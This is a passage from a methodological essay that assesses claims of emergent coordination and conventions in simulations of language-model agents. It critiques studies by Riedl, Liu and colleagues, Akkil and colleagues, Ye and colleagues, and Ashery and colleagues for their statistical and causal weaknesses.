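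Hoel still recommends equal weights but reports that gains also appear without them. However, dividing by $\log_2 n$ favours descriptions with fewer states. Suppose a system has eight states in two groups of four and moves at random within its current group. Effective information is 1 bit with or without grouping, so the original measure shows no emergence, but the revised score rises from 1/3 to 1 with grouping. Hoel presents a case like this as one the original measure missed. One could equally say that the two descriptions carry the same information and only the divisor changed.

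Neither version tests whether agents interact. The four states could just as well be the moods of a single agent.

Lionel Barnett and Anil Seth proposed a related idea, dynamical independence. A system-level variable is dynamically independent if, once its own past is known, the agents' states do not improve predictions of its future. The persisting parity meets this condition, and so does the shared value of two agents that copy each other. But the condition can also hold for a variable that describes two agents that ignore each other and never change.

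### Ten agents and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applies the approach of Rosas and colleagues to language-model agents playing a guessing game. Ten agents each choose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate, do not see one another's guesses and do not know how many others there are. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

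The game is hard for identical agents. If the target is 83, ten agents that all guess 8 total 80, and ten that all guess 9 total 90. To reach 83 with these guesses, seven agents have to guess 8 and three have to guess 9, but they can't arrange who guesses which.

Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three prompts, using a version of GPT-4.1 from April 2025:

- The plain prompt explained the game and told agents to guess the midpoint of the range that the feedback still allowed.
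- The persona prompt added a short character description, such as a quantum engineer who likes classical music.
- The third prompt kept the persona and also told agents to think about what others might guess.

The third prompt is more directive than the paper's summary suggests. It tells agents to consider what roles others may be playing and to "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group". If those groups divide the work better, they are partly following instructions.

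The proportion of groups that found the target did not differ significantly between the prompts. Riedl then used four tests to look for differences in how the groups coordinated:

1. Does the group's total error predict its own next value better than the ten agents do separately? This is the score $\Psi$.
2. For each pair of agents, how much do their current guesses reveal jointly, but not separately, about the pair's next guesses?
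3. How much do three agents jointly reveal about the next group error, and how much of that is missing from the best pair among them?
4. Do some agents consistently guess higher than others, or change their guesses at different rates?

The fourth test uses regression. The other three use mutual information, after sorting each quantity into a high half and a low half.

### Short records and shuffled data

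The games were short, and about 23% of groups finished before round ten. Estimates of mutual information from so few rounds are unreliable. Two unrelated coins will usually show some dependence over ten tosses by chance, and the average estimate is about 0.07 bits, although the true value is 0. In $\Psi$, this error is added once and subtracted ten times, so it tends to lower the score. The pair test has many more combinations to estimate from the same few rounds, so the error in the information that the two agents jointly give is larger, roughly 0.65 bits, and it raises the result.

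Riedl therefore compared each group with shuffled copies of its own data, which contain similar chance patterns. The table shows how shuffling would change the guesses of three agents over four rounds.

| Round | As recorded | Swapped within each round | Each agent shifted separately | Pairs of rounds reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 9, 7 | 9, 7, 5 | 5, 8, 9 | 6, 8, 9 |
| 2 | 6, 9, 8 | 8, 6, 9 | 6, 9, 7 | 5, 8, 7 |
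| 3 | 6, 8, 9 | 6, 9, 8 | 6, 9, 7 | 5, 9, 7 |
| 4 | 5, 8, 7 | 7, 5, 8 | 5, 8, 8 | 6, 9, 8 |

Swapping guesses among agents within a round keeps the round's total but removes roles, such as the first agent's habit of guessing low. Shifting each agent's guesses in time separately keeps each agent's own pattern but breaks the alignment between agents. Reordering whole rounds keeps each round's guesses together and changes only the order of the rounds.

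According to the paper's main text, shuffling over time disrupts the alignment between agents, as shifting them separately does, but according to the appendix, the program moves blocks of rounds for all agents together. If the appendix is right, a difference between a group and its shuffled copies would show that the order of rounds matters. Agents that each respond to the feedback, without adapting to one another, could also produce that difference.

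### What Riedl found

| Test | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\Psi$ above its shuffled value (p-value) | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Groups with significant pair synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Three agents jointly predict the group error (p-value) | 0.97 | 0.85 | < 0.001 |
| What the third agent adds to the best pair | A little (p = 0.026) | About 0 | About 0 |

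The evidence from $\Psi$ is weaker than the p-values suggest. About 3.5% of groups were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. A test that pooled all 600 groups was highly significant, which can happen if many groups show a slight effect in the same direction or if a few p-values are extremely small. The pooled result may reflect a slight average tendency toward emergence, but it does not show that a typical group was emergent.

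The p-values in the first row are also for an adjusted score rather than $\Psi$ itself. Riedl subtracted the median score of each group's shuffled copies from the group's own score. Synergy is guaranteed only when the original score is positive, but the adjusted score can be positive even when the original is negative. For example, a group that scores −0.5 ends up at +0.1 if the median for its shuffled copies is −0.6. One group's adjusted score reached 4.88. $\Psi$ cannot exceed 1 bit when the group error has only two categories, so the median for that group's shuffled copies must have been below −3.8.

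The results for pair synergy depend heavily on the analysis. When Riedl sorted guesses into three categories instead of two and removed steady trends, the plain and persona groups showed clear synergy and the third prompt's groups showed none (p = 0.99). Riedl then subtracted the behaviour of simple programs that follow the feedback by always guessing the midpoint, and only the third prompt's groups showed synergy (p = 0.025). Riedl treats this stricter comparison as the better guide, and it does address the right alternative explanation, but the finding needs repeating on new data because it reverses with the choice of correction.

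The prompts differed most clearly in the third test. Any three agents' guesses carried information about the next group error under the third prompt, but almost none under the other two. Adding a third agent to the best pair provided no further information, which suggests that the agents were aligned rather than complementary. More groups also had agents with lasting differences under the persona prompt than under the plain one, and more still under the third.

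Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, although groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014). The estimated benefit of the third prompt through synergy was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053). Riedl concludes that prompts can turn "mere aggregates" into "higher-order collectives". A more cautious conclusion is that the prompts changed how the agents' guesses related to one another but did not detectably change how often groups won.

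The shared feedback also makes these results hard to interpret. The agents influence one another, because each agent's guess affects the total and therefore what all ten hear next. But they also all respond to the same message at the same time. One way to separate these effects would be to give a whole group the feedback recorded in another group's game. Its members would still share a signal but could not affect it.

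Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, running 100 groups per prompt. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

| Model | Success: plain | Success: persona | Success: thinking about others | $\Psi$, all groups pooled (p-value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% | 0.015 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% | 0.66 |
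| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% | < 0.001 |

The paper reports strong evidence of emergence for the three larger models, but Gemini's pooled result for $\Psi$ is not significant. Its adjusted scores were above zero under two of the prompts. Groups can pass the fourth test and still fail at the task. Between 80% and 92% of Llama 3.1 8B's groups had agents with lasting differences, yet most of them never found the target. Qwen3's agents often reasoned in circles when the feedback seemed contradictory, so Riedl told them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering.

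### When such a score is worth calculating

These scores suit claims about complementary behaviour, such as agents dividing a task so that one does what another leaves undone. They are a poor choice for claims that a population came to agree, because copying counts as redundancy. They also fail when every run ends the same way. If all agents choose word A in every run, the outcome has no uncertainty to reduce, so the mutual information is zero however the agents reached that outcome. The spread of outcomes across runs is a simpler measure of agreement and easier to interpret.

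If a researcher can repeat a simulation with the same agents, 500 runs provide 500 observations of how round five relates to round six, which is far better than ten rounds from a single game. The non-interacting baseline needs the same number of runs.

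## Testing what causes the outcome and how far the result holds

Even when an outcome depends on interaction and nothing in the code or prompts fixes it in advance, it may be unclear which of the agents' rules produces it. It may also be unclear whether the outcome would recur in another run, with another language model or with a slightly different prompt.

### Different rules can produce the same pattern

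Schelling's board ends up about equally segregated whether households want half their neighbours to be like themselves or just want three neighbours of their own group. Nobody could tell from the final map which rule the households followed, so Epstein treats a rule that generates a pattern as only a candidate explanation.

Language-model agents raise the same problem. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, simulated a block of 32 homes in mid-century America, where 30% of the residents were Black at the start. They measured the gap between the rates at which white and Black households moved out. They then added one sentence to every household's description and ran the block again. Two of these sentences had similar effects on the gap:

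| Added sentence | White households leaving per period | Black households leaving per period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 3.4% | 2.4 points |
| The family would rather live mostly among its own kind | 8.7% | 3.8% | 4.9 points |
| The family expects neighbours like itself to leave soon | 10.4% | 5.9% | 4.5 points |

The gap roughly doubles whether families prefer similar neighbours or expect them to leave, so it cannot be used to distinguish the two explanations. We can distinguish them by the Black departure rate, which hardly changes when families prefer similar neighbours but rises by almost three-quarters when they expect similar neighbours to leave.

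### Requiring several patterns at once

Ecologists have made this kind of comparison into a general strategy called pattern-oriented modelling, described in *Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems* (Grimm, Revilla and colleagues, 2005). The modeller lists several patterns seen in the real system, preferably at different scales, and builds a model in which each could appear. The modeller then rejects candidate rules that cannot reproduce all the patterns at once.

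Vole numbers, for example, often rise and fall in cycles. *Post-Hoc Pattern-Oriented Testing and Tuning of an Existing Large Model* explains that such cycles usually contain too little information to identify their cause. Useful additional patterns include how the cycles change with weather, latitude and the type of predator, and how voles behave when they are crowded or scarce.

Suppose two models both match the vole counts. In one, vole numbers cycle because weasels eat the voles, and weasel numbers rise and fall a little later than vole numbers. In the other, they cycle because the voles strip the vegetation and then starve. If the real cycles are weaker where predators also hunt other prey, the weasel model can explain the difference, because those predators do not starve when voles become scarce, while the vegetation model gives no reason to expect it.

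Railsback and his colleague Harvey used this method to test the trout model described earlier. According to *Modifying and parameterizing the individual-based model inSTREAM*, the model's rule for choosing habitat could reproduce six observed patterns in how salmon and trout respond to their surroundings. A rule that sent every fish where it would grow fastest might match some such patterns, but it would give trout no reason to avoid predators.

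Matching several patterns is strong evidence for a rule only if the patterns are reasonably independent. A wrong rule with an even chance of matching any one pattern has a 1 in 64 chance of matching six independent patterns, but a 1 in 2 chance if the six always occur together.

How researchers score a match can also affect the result. *Temporal plasticity in habitat selection criteria explains patterns of animal dispersal* compares models against up to nine patterns using six scoring methods. The same rules for choosing habitat scored best under all six. But one method, which accounts for how closely the patterns are related and could use only four of the patterns, gave a different value for another setting than the other five did.

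With pattern-oriented modelling, researchers can choose only among rules that somebody has thought of, and a rule that matches every pattern may still not be the cause. In a simulation, they can also change one rule and observe what happens.

### Adding one rule and comparing matched runs

Liu and colleagues developed a method for this, called RePair. It has four steps, which they demonstrated in full on the residential block:

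1. Calibrate the world before testing any rule. The program must work correctly, agents must be able to take the relevant actions, and the outcome must have room to move in both directions. When households could choose any number of actions per period, they mostly chatted and followed their routines, and decisions to move appeared in only one of six runs. When they had to choose a single action, such decisions appeared in all six. The logs also revealed that the program had failed to carry out some decisions to move, so the researchers fixed it and repeated the affected runs.
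2. Write the candidate rule as one sentence and predict its effect. For example, if families would rather not live where most neighbours are of another kind, the gap should widen. The researchers also prepare several wordings with the same meaning.
3. Run matched pairs. One run includes the sentence and the other leaves it out, while the language model, background descriptions and starting conditions stay the same. The researchers repeat this for many configurations, each a combination of a language model and particular wordings.
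4. Read the logs to see whether agents did what the proposed mechanism requires, and in the right order.

If $Y_i(r)$ is the outcome of configuration $i$ with rule $r$ and $Y_i(0)$ is the outcome without it, the average effect over $n$ configurations is

$$\Delta_r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[Y_i(r) - Y_i(0)\bigr]$$

Liu and colleagues reverse the sign of the effect for a rule that should lower the outcome, then divide the effect by its standard deviation across configurations to measure how consistent it is. Families' reluctance to live among a different majority widened the gap by 3.6 points, with a standard deviation of about 2.8. Dislike of living beside families of another kind widened it more, by 4.3 points, but less consistently, with a standard deviation of about 3.9.

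When families were reluctant to live among a different majority, the white departure rate rose from 5.8% to 11.2%, but the Black rate rose only from 3.4% to 5.2%. This difference is surprising because Black households started as the minority and so had more reason to leave. Its cause is unclear. White households may have become the minority later, since newcomers arrived in equal numbers from both groups. The language models may also have reproduced patterns of white flight from their training data.

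### Four simulated worlds

Liu and colleagues applied RePair to four worlds. They call an effect established if its 90% interval lies entirely on the predicted side of zero.

| World | Outcome | Configurations | Rules with an established effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residential segregation | Gap between white and Black departure rates | 12 | 5 of 8 |
| Public goods | Share of decisions in which an agent contributes anything | 268 | 3 of 5 |
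| Group discussion | Shift in average opinion | 24 | 1 of 5 |
| Cooperation among changing partners | Average contribution | 16 | 3 of 5 |

Of the 23 rules, 12 had an established effect. If none of the rules had an effect, only about one would pass this test by chance. So most of the 12 probably did change the outcome, but not necessarily in the way described in the theory behind them.

The public-goods world is by far the largest, with 268 configurations and 1,608 runs. Four agents play for up to ten periods. In each period, every agent receives 20 credits and decides how many to put into a shared project. Each credit contributed returns 0.4 credits to each of the four agents, so the group gains 0.6 credits overall while the contributor loses 0.6. Agents can then pay to punish one another.

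Telling agents to take the option that leaves them the most credits had the largest effect in this world. It cut the share of decisions with any contribution from 85% to about 6%. This result is expected because, punishment aside, an individual earns the most by keeping everything, so the instruction is nearly the same as telling agents not to contribute.

It also makes one of the reliability figures less impressive. Liu and colleagues drew repeated samples from their 268 configurations and found that eight were always enough to identify the strongest rule. But that rule, the instruction to maximise credits, was very easy to identify. Samples of 40 gave the same conclusions about all five rules as the full set only 80% of the time.

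Another sentence described agents as willing to spend credits to make a point. They acted on it, since punishments per run rose from 6.7 to about 22. In the human experiment that inspired this world, punishment kept contributions high. Among the agents, the share of decisions with a contribution fell by 2.7 percentage points, although the average amount rose by 1.45 credits.

The logs from runs without the sentence suggest why. Agents were willing to punish, but punishment did not lead the others to contribute more. Agents that had just been punished contributed no more in the next period than other agents did, and about half of all punishments went to agents that were already contributing at least their group's average.

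In the discussion world, too, the agents' behaviour changed without producing the predicted outcome. Agents told to say what they really thought spoke two and a half times as often. Their opinions stayed near the middle, although the theory predicted that they would become more extreme.

### Contributions that changed before anyone could copy

The world with changing partners tests whether cooperation spreads from one group to another. Sixteen agents sit at four tables of four and play the contribution game for five periods, without punishment. The groups change every period so that no two agents meet twice. Agents decide privately, then see what everyone at their table contributed before the next period begins. If generosity spreads, an agent that sees large contributions should give more at its next table, and could then influence agents that have not yet met the original givers.

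When agents were told, in one added sentence, that they tend to do what the people around them are doing, average contributions rose by 1.76 credits from a baseline of 5.93. The effect was established and in the predicted direction. A paper that ended with this result could have reported that cooperation had spread by imitation.

The first period shows why that would be wrong:

| Rule in the added sentence | Contribution in the first period | Change in the first period | Average change over all five periods |
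|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 | – | – |
| Do what people around you were doing | 7.3 | +1.6 | +1.8 |
| Treat others' contributions as what people normally do | 6.4 | +0.7 | +0.9 |
| One person easing off makes little difference | 4.5 | −1.2 | −1.8 |

In the first period, agents hadn't seen each other's contributions, so they had nothing to copy. But the sentence about copying still raised contributions by 1.6 credits in that period, nearly as much as its average effect over the whole run. It must therefore have changed agents' decisions in some way other than by making them copy. Perhaps the language models associate going along with others with being cooperative.

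The result does not rule out copying in later periods. The sentence about easing off had a larger effect over the whole run than in the first period, before agents had seen one another's contributions. The increase could come from social influence, repeated play or chance. Testing for influence requires a separate change to what agents can see, as Liu and colleagues point out.

One such test would use four versions of the simulation, with and without the copying sentence, each showing either the real contributions or contributions from other runs on the screen. If the sentence raised contributions by 1.8 credits with the real screen and 1.6 with the substitute, only 0.2 credits of its effect would depend on agents influencing one another.

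Another test would make one agent contribute all 20 credits in the first period. The researcher would look at agents that had met someone from the generous agent's first table but had not yet met the generous agent itself. If, averaged over many runs, these agents give more than in matched runs without the generous agent, the increase must have passed through other agents.

### What one run can show

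Chance affects every run, so a single dramatic result can mislead. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town in which ten agents live for 15 days. The agents can pass laws, steal, attack one another and burn down buildings, and they die if they run out of energy or the others vote to remove them. The researchers compared five versions of the town that differed only in the language models behind the agents.

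| Language model | Agents alive at the end | What happened in the reported run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | No crimes, and 332 votes on 58 proposals |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | Crime continued throughout |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | Violence and arson, with every agent dead within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | Little crime and no votes |
| A mixture of all four | 3 of 10 | Crime rose quickly and then levelled off |

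Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times and report that its general character was the same each time. However, their figures come from one representative run per version, and they don't state in the main text how many runs they did or how many ended in collapse.

That count would make a large difference to what readers can conclude. Suppose a town collapses with probability $p$, and $n$ independent runs all end in collapse. The chance of this is $p^n$. A standard 95% interval leaves out any $p$ for which that chance is below 2.5%, so its lower limit is

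$$p_{\text{low}} = 0.025^{1/n}$$

and its upper limit is 100%.

| Number of runs, all ending in collapse | 95% interval for the probability of collapse |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
| 3 | 29% to 100% |
| 5 | 48% to 100% |
| 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 30 | 88% to 100% |

One collapse in one run shows that collapse is possible and rules out only very small probabilities. Ten collapses in ten runs would show that collapse is the usual result. Thirty runs without a collapse would still be consistent with a collapse probability of up to about 12%.

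Showing that two models differ can take only a few runs if the results are clear-cut. Suppose that all four Grok towns collapse and all four Claude towns survive. There are 70 ways to pick which four of the eight towns collapse, and only two of them separate the models perfectly. If the model made no difference, the probability of a perfect split would be 2/70, or about 3%. With only one town of each kind, a split would be no evidence of a difference, because any single collapse separates the two models.

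Akkil and colleagues say they make no statistical claims about which model is better, and that their observations are illustrations. The study is still useful because it shows that such towns can collapse and records in detail how one did.

### Why the run is the unit of analysis

Ten agents died in the Grok town. Agents in one town share its buildings, resources and conflicts, so the same events can contribute to several deaths, and another run might avoid those events altogether. Counting the deaths as ten independent observations would wrongly give this single run the same interval as ten collapses in ten runs, 69% to 100%.

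The earlier formula for the spread of outcomes across runs shows how much information is lost. If $\rho$ is the average correlation between two agents' outcomes across runs, $N$ agents in one run provide as much information about the average outcome as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent agents. With a correlation of 0.5, ten agents are worth 1.8 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand agents are worth 9.9, and no number of agents in one run can be worth more than ten. The correlation describes how agents' outcomes vary together from run to run, so researchers need several runs to estimate it.

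Counting actions instead of agents makes the problem worse. In the mixed-model town, the three Grok agents committed 10 violations in 2,277 actions, a rate of 0.4%, compared with 4.6% in the all-Grok town. Akkil and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that a mostly law-abiding population restrained the Grok agents.

That may be right, but one of those three agents committed nine of the ten violations. Agents on the same model can also differ widely. In the mixed town, two of the three agents running on Gemini committed 114 and 102 violations, and the third committed three. The evidence for restraint comes from three agents in one run, compared with one run of another town, not from 2,277 independent decisions.

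### Changes that should not matter

Repeating a simulation shows how much chance matters, but every repeat uses the same model and prompts. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, propose varying those too. Their framework, TRAILS, organises the checks into three levels of simulation design:

- The agent level covers the language model and each agent's persona, goals, beliefs and memory.
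- The interaction level covers who interacts, when and by which actions, as well as any intervention being tested.
- The system level covers the social network, recommendation rules and institutions, and the size and make-up of the population.

The most striking result comes from a separate branch, which covers changes in presentation, such as putting the same information in a table instead of a paragraph. Two agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each with instructions in its persona to play strategically and maximise its payoff. The researchers wrote the persona as either a paragraph or a descriptive list, intended to mean the same thing, and ran each version 30 times.

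With GPT-5.2, agents that received the list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than agents that received the paragraph. The difference was about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 1 with DeepSeek V3.2. A researcher who used only DeepSeek would have concluded that the choice between a paragraph and a list hardly matters. With only GPT-5.2, the same researcher could have reported either a cooperative society or a selfish one, depending on which format the agents received.

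The same team's follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), found nearly the same differences. It also compared agents playing each other with agents playing four simple programs, such as one that always cooperates. The table shows how far GPT-5.2's cooperation rate changed in each case, ignoring direction.

| Change in the persona's format | Average change against simple programs | Change when two agents play each other |
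|---|---|---|
| Paragraph to list | 27.1 points | 75.2 points |
| Paragraph to table | 58.9 points | 1.2 points |

Tests against the simple programs did not predict which persona format would disrupt cooperation between agents. The table had a larger effect than the list against the programs, but two agents with table personas cooperated with each other about 97% of the time, almost as often as two agents with paragraph personas. Cooperation between agents broke down with the list instead.

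Liu and colleagues found that the effects of their rules also depended on wording and position. They wrote 26 versions of a sentence about an agent's dislike of ending up with less than others, and half of them moved contributions in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Another sentence told agents to contribute about as much as they expected others to. Its effect fell from 12 points to about 4 when the researchers moved it from the end of an agent's description to near the beginning.

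Checks of this kind also need repeating. Both TRAILS studies simulated a social network in which 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation repost and reply to one another. In the first study, showing GPT-5.2 agents ten posts instead of five raised the share of interactions between like-minded agents from 54.2% to 56.8% (p = 0.003). In the follow-up, the same change made a difference of only 0.6 percentage points, which was not significant.

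The two studies also differ on the effect of how often agents are active, which was not significant in the first but appeared in all four models in the follow-up. One reason may be that the first study did not adjust its p-values for the number of comparisons. The follow-up did, and it also matched its runs, which makes small differences easier to detect.

A result that changes with the setup can still be valid. In the first study, 46% of interactions were between like-minded agents when the starting network was only slightly sorted by opinion, and about 54% when it was more sorted. The starting network is part of the social situation, so this finding limits the claim to networks with enough initial sorting. Whether the prompt is written as a paragraph or a list is not part of the situation, so a change in outcome caused by the format is evidence about the prompt rather than about cooperation.

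No study can vary everything, since even testing three formats on four models with 30 runs each takes 360 runs. Ye and colleagues suggest first varying the choices most closely related to the claimed mechanism, and requiring more checks for a policy recommendation than for an exploratory result.

### From the simulation to human society

A result can hold across new runs, wordings and models and still be wrong about people. Language models learn from similar texts, so several may make the same mistake. Whether agents behave like people needs separate evidence, as Ye and colleagues note in the follow-up.

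| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This rule changes the outcome in this simulation | Matched runs with and without the rule |
| The outcome changes because agents copy one another | Runs in which agents see no contributions, or contributions from other runs |
| Agents built on language models generally behave this way | Other models, wordings and formats |
| People behave this way | Data on people, including how they respond to a change |

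The worlds that Liu and colleagues built show that a working simulation can behave very differently from people. In human experiments, punishment sustained contributions and discussion made opinions more extreme, but neither effect appeared among the agents. The researchers chose not to adjust their worlds to match the human results, and they recommend using such simulations to screen explanations before testing them on people.

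The last claim in the table needs evidence that individuals follow something like the proposed rule, in addition to a match with the human total. The earlier comparison of people and agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma showed that a match alone is not enough. On the Mechanism Plausibility Scale, evidence about individuals separates the higher levels from a mere match.

For a policy claim, the most useful test is to compare the change a policy causes in the simulation with the change it causes among people. Suppose that people contribute 4 credits without punishment and 12 with it. A simulation that gives 8 credits in both cases matches the average but wrongly implies that punishment has no effect. A simulation that gives 8 and 16 gets both levels wrong but correctly predicts the 8-credit increase, which is what someone deciding whether to allow punishment needs to know.

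The human data should also be new to the language model, so that it cannot reproduce a result it learned in training. Researchers can ensure this by publishing the simulation's prediction before running the experiment with people. If the prediction fails, they still have to find out whether the proposed rule is wrong or the agents interpreted it differently from people.

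## A full assessment of one claim: shared conventions among language-model agents

In May 2025, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli reported in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (*Science Advances*) that populations of language-model agents spontaneously agree on shared conventions. This claim of emergence is unusually well documented. Ashery and colleagues repeated their runs, tested single agents and published their prompts. Two critics then argued that the result was an illusion, Ashery and colleagues replied, and later studies extended the experiment. There is now enough evidence to apply most of the checks described so far.

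### The naming game

A convention is a practice, such as driving on the left, that everyone in a group follows although another would work just as well. The naming game is a simple model of how a convention could arise without a leader. In the standard version, each agent keeps a list of names for an object. Two agents meet at random, and one says a name from its list. If the listener's list also contains that name, both agents delete all their other names. Otherwise, the listener adds the name.

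Suppose the speaker's list is A and B and the listener's is B and C. If the speaker says B, both agents keep only B. If it says A, the listener adds A to its list. Each deletion makes the surviving name more likely to be used in later meetings, and eventually the whole population uses one name. People playing laboratory versions of the game also reach agreement, although they see only what their own partners choose.

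### The experiment

Ashery and colleagues used populations of 24 agents in most of their runs. At each step, the program pairs two agents at random, and each picks one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent's prompt lists its last five interactions, including both players' choices and the payoff. The program shuffles the list of letters every time so that agents can't agree by picking whichever comes first.

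The prompt describes a 100-round game between two players in which each player wants to maximise its own points. It does not mention the other 22 agents. Agents therefore have a reason to match their current partner, but nobody has asked them to agree as a group.

All agents in a population ran on the same model, either Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The main outcome was the success rate, the share of interactions in which the two agents matched. It would stay at about 10% if agents chose independently and evenly among ten letters, but it rose to nearly 100% with all four models. With every model except Llama 2, the population had a convention within 15 rounds of 24 interactions, or about 30 interactions per agent. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement.

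Agreement in these experiments is good evidence of interaction only in runs where agents had no clear favourite. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly picked A from the start. The population settled on A, but most agents would have agreed on it without interacting.

### Even first choices, uneven outcomes

To test for a preference, Ashery and colleagues limited the choice to Q and M. They recorded thousands of first choices by agents with empty memories, then ran 40 populations per model. The raw counts are in the supplement to their preprint, *The Dynamics of Social Conventions in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024).

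| Model | First choices of M | Populations that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

None of the first-choice figures differs significantly from 50%. Ashery and colleagues report uneven outcomes, which they call a collective bias, for all four models. The evidence for Claude is weak, because a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. The evidence is strongest for Llama 3. Its agents leaned slightly towards Q at first, if at all, so the population cannot simply have amplified a small initial preference for M.

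The pair of names the agents choose between also matters. Llama 3 populations settled on X over Y and on Alice over Bob in all 40 runs, but they chose F over J in only 24 of 40, which could easily be chance.

Ashery and colleagues traced the bias to how agents respond to their memories. After one interaction, a Llama 3.1 agent almost always repeated a letter that had matched and almost always switched to its partner's letter after a mismatch. If both players in a mismatched pair switch, they swap letters, which favours neither Q nor M.

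The responses become lopsided after two interactions. An agent that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose M 55% of the time. With the letters swapped (M against Q, then Q against M), an agent that treated them alike would choose M 45% of the time, but the agent chose M 85% of the time. As more agents choose M, more of them match on M and then repeat it.

The agents were unbiased only in their first choice. Ashery and colleagues say that the collective bias is hard to deduce from isolated agents, which is true of agents with empty memories. But they found the source of the bias by giving single agents the histories that arise during the game.

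### Overturning a convention

Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly a population holds its convention. They gave every agent a memory of agreement on one letter and then introduced committed agents, which always chose the other letter. The table shows how many committed agents it took to convert everyone else.

| Model | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
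| Llama 3.1 | 10 of 24 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama 2 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q on their own. Sixteen of 24 is a majority, so the Llama 2 result is little evidence for the power of a committed minority. Comparisons between models also need some caution because the Llama 3 test used larger populations, a memory of three interactions instead of five, and only three runs per condition, compared with ten for the other models.

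### Whether the code forces agreement

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, made two objections. First, they argue that Ashery and colleagues' code contains the rule that both agents delete all other names after a match, so a word that has matched once is mechanically more likely to match again. They therefore consider it trivial that the language model keeps picking that word.

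This objection seems to be about the wrong program. Barrie and Törnberg cite the file NG_module.py. According to the guide in *AI-norms*, Barrie's copy of the code repository, that file helps generate data for the theoretical naming game, which Ashery and colleagues ran for comparison. In their supplement, Ashery and colleagues describe the deletion rule only for the theoretical model.

The histories shown to the language models also count against the objection. One of them belongs to an agent that mismatched with Q and then matched on M. Q is still in that agent's memory, but it would be gone if the program had deleted everything except the matched letter.

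Surprisingly, *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) does not say this. It defends the rule as an integral part of the naming game and says that it "is implemented accordingly", which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' own description of the agents' memory. It also argues that a rule that treats all letters alike cannot explain why populations prefer M, which is a good answer whichever program contains the rule.

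A later experiment makes the dispute less important. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) specifies that agents in its version of the game remember their last five interactions, including those where they failed to match. Nearly all populations still reach agreement, so the deletion rule is not necessary for agreement.

Even if the code had contained the rule, the agreement could still have been emergent, just as segregation emerges from the threshold rule in Schelling's model. But the result would then have been evidence mostly about the naming game, which researchers already understood, rather than about language models.

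### Whether the models already know the answer

Barrie and Törnberg's other objection is that language models have read about games like this one and may be reproducing what they have read. To test this, they gave 14 models the game's rules and asked three questions, ten times per model:

- Does the set-up resemble a known model or theory in social science?
- What is the best move after a success?
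- How will the game converge globally?

GPT-4.1 labelled the answers, and Barrie and Törnberg checked its labels by hand. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a choice that had matched. Fewer, though still many, predicted how the game would converge. In the example that Barrie and Törnberg print, GPT-4.1 correctly predicts that the players will settle on a single action, though it does not identify the game as the naming game.

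Models in this field often recognize the experiment they are in, as the audit of 576 simulation studies found. If they know only how to play, their agreement can still be emergent, because any agent has to get its rule from somewhere. It would be a more serious problem if they agreed because they already knew the expected outcome. But an agent can't work out whether to say Q or M just from knowing that such games end in agreement.

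The reply makes several points, which do not all answer the same charge.

| Point in the reply | Charge it addresses | How well it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Models think they are playing one opponent | They know how populations converge | Fairly well, though only for agents that have not yet played |
| Repeating the first match for ever would prevent wider agreement | They recite the best move | Well |
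| Committed agents can overturn a convention | They follow a fixed script | Well, but a flexible strategy learned in training remains possible |
| Llama 3.1 abandons Q on its own | They reproduce a known result | Well |
| Even first choices lead to uneven outcomes | They reproduce a known result | Well, because theory gives Q and M equal chances |

Flint Ashery and colleagues asked eight models, five times each, whether they were facing one player or a whole population, and every answer was one player. The eight included three of the four models from the original experiment. However, the questions were about the rules alone. An agent whose memory shows partners choosing inconsistently might start to suspect that it has several partners, as some people did in a laboratory version of the game.

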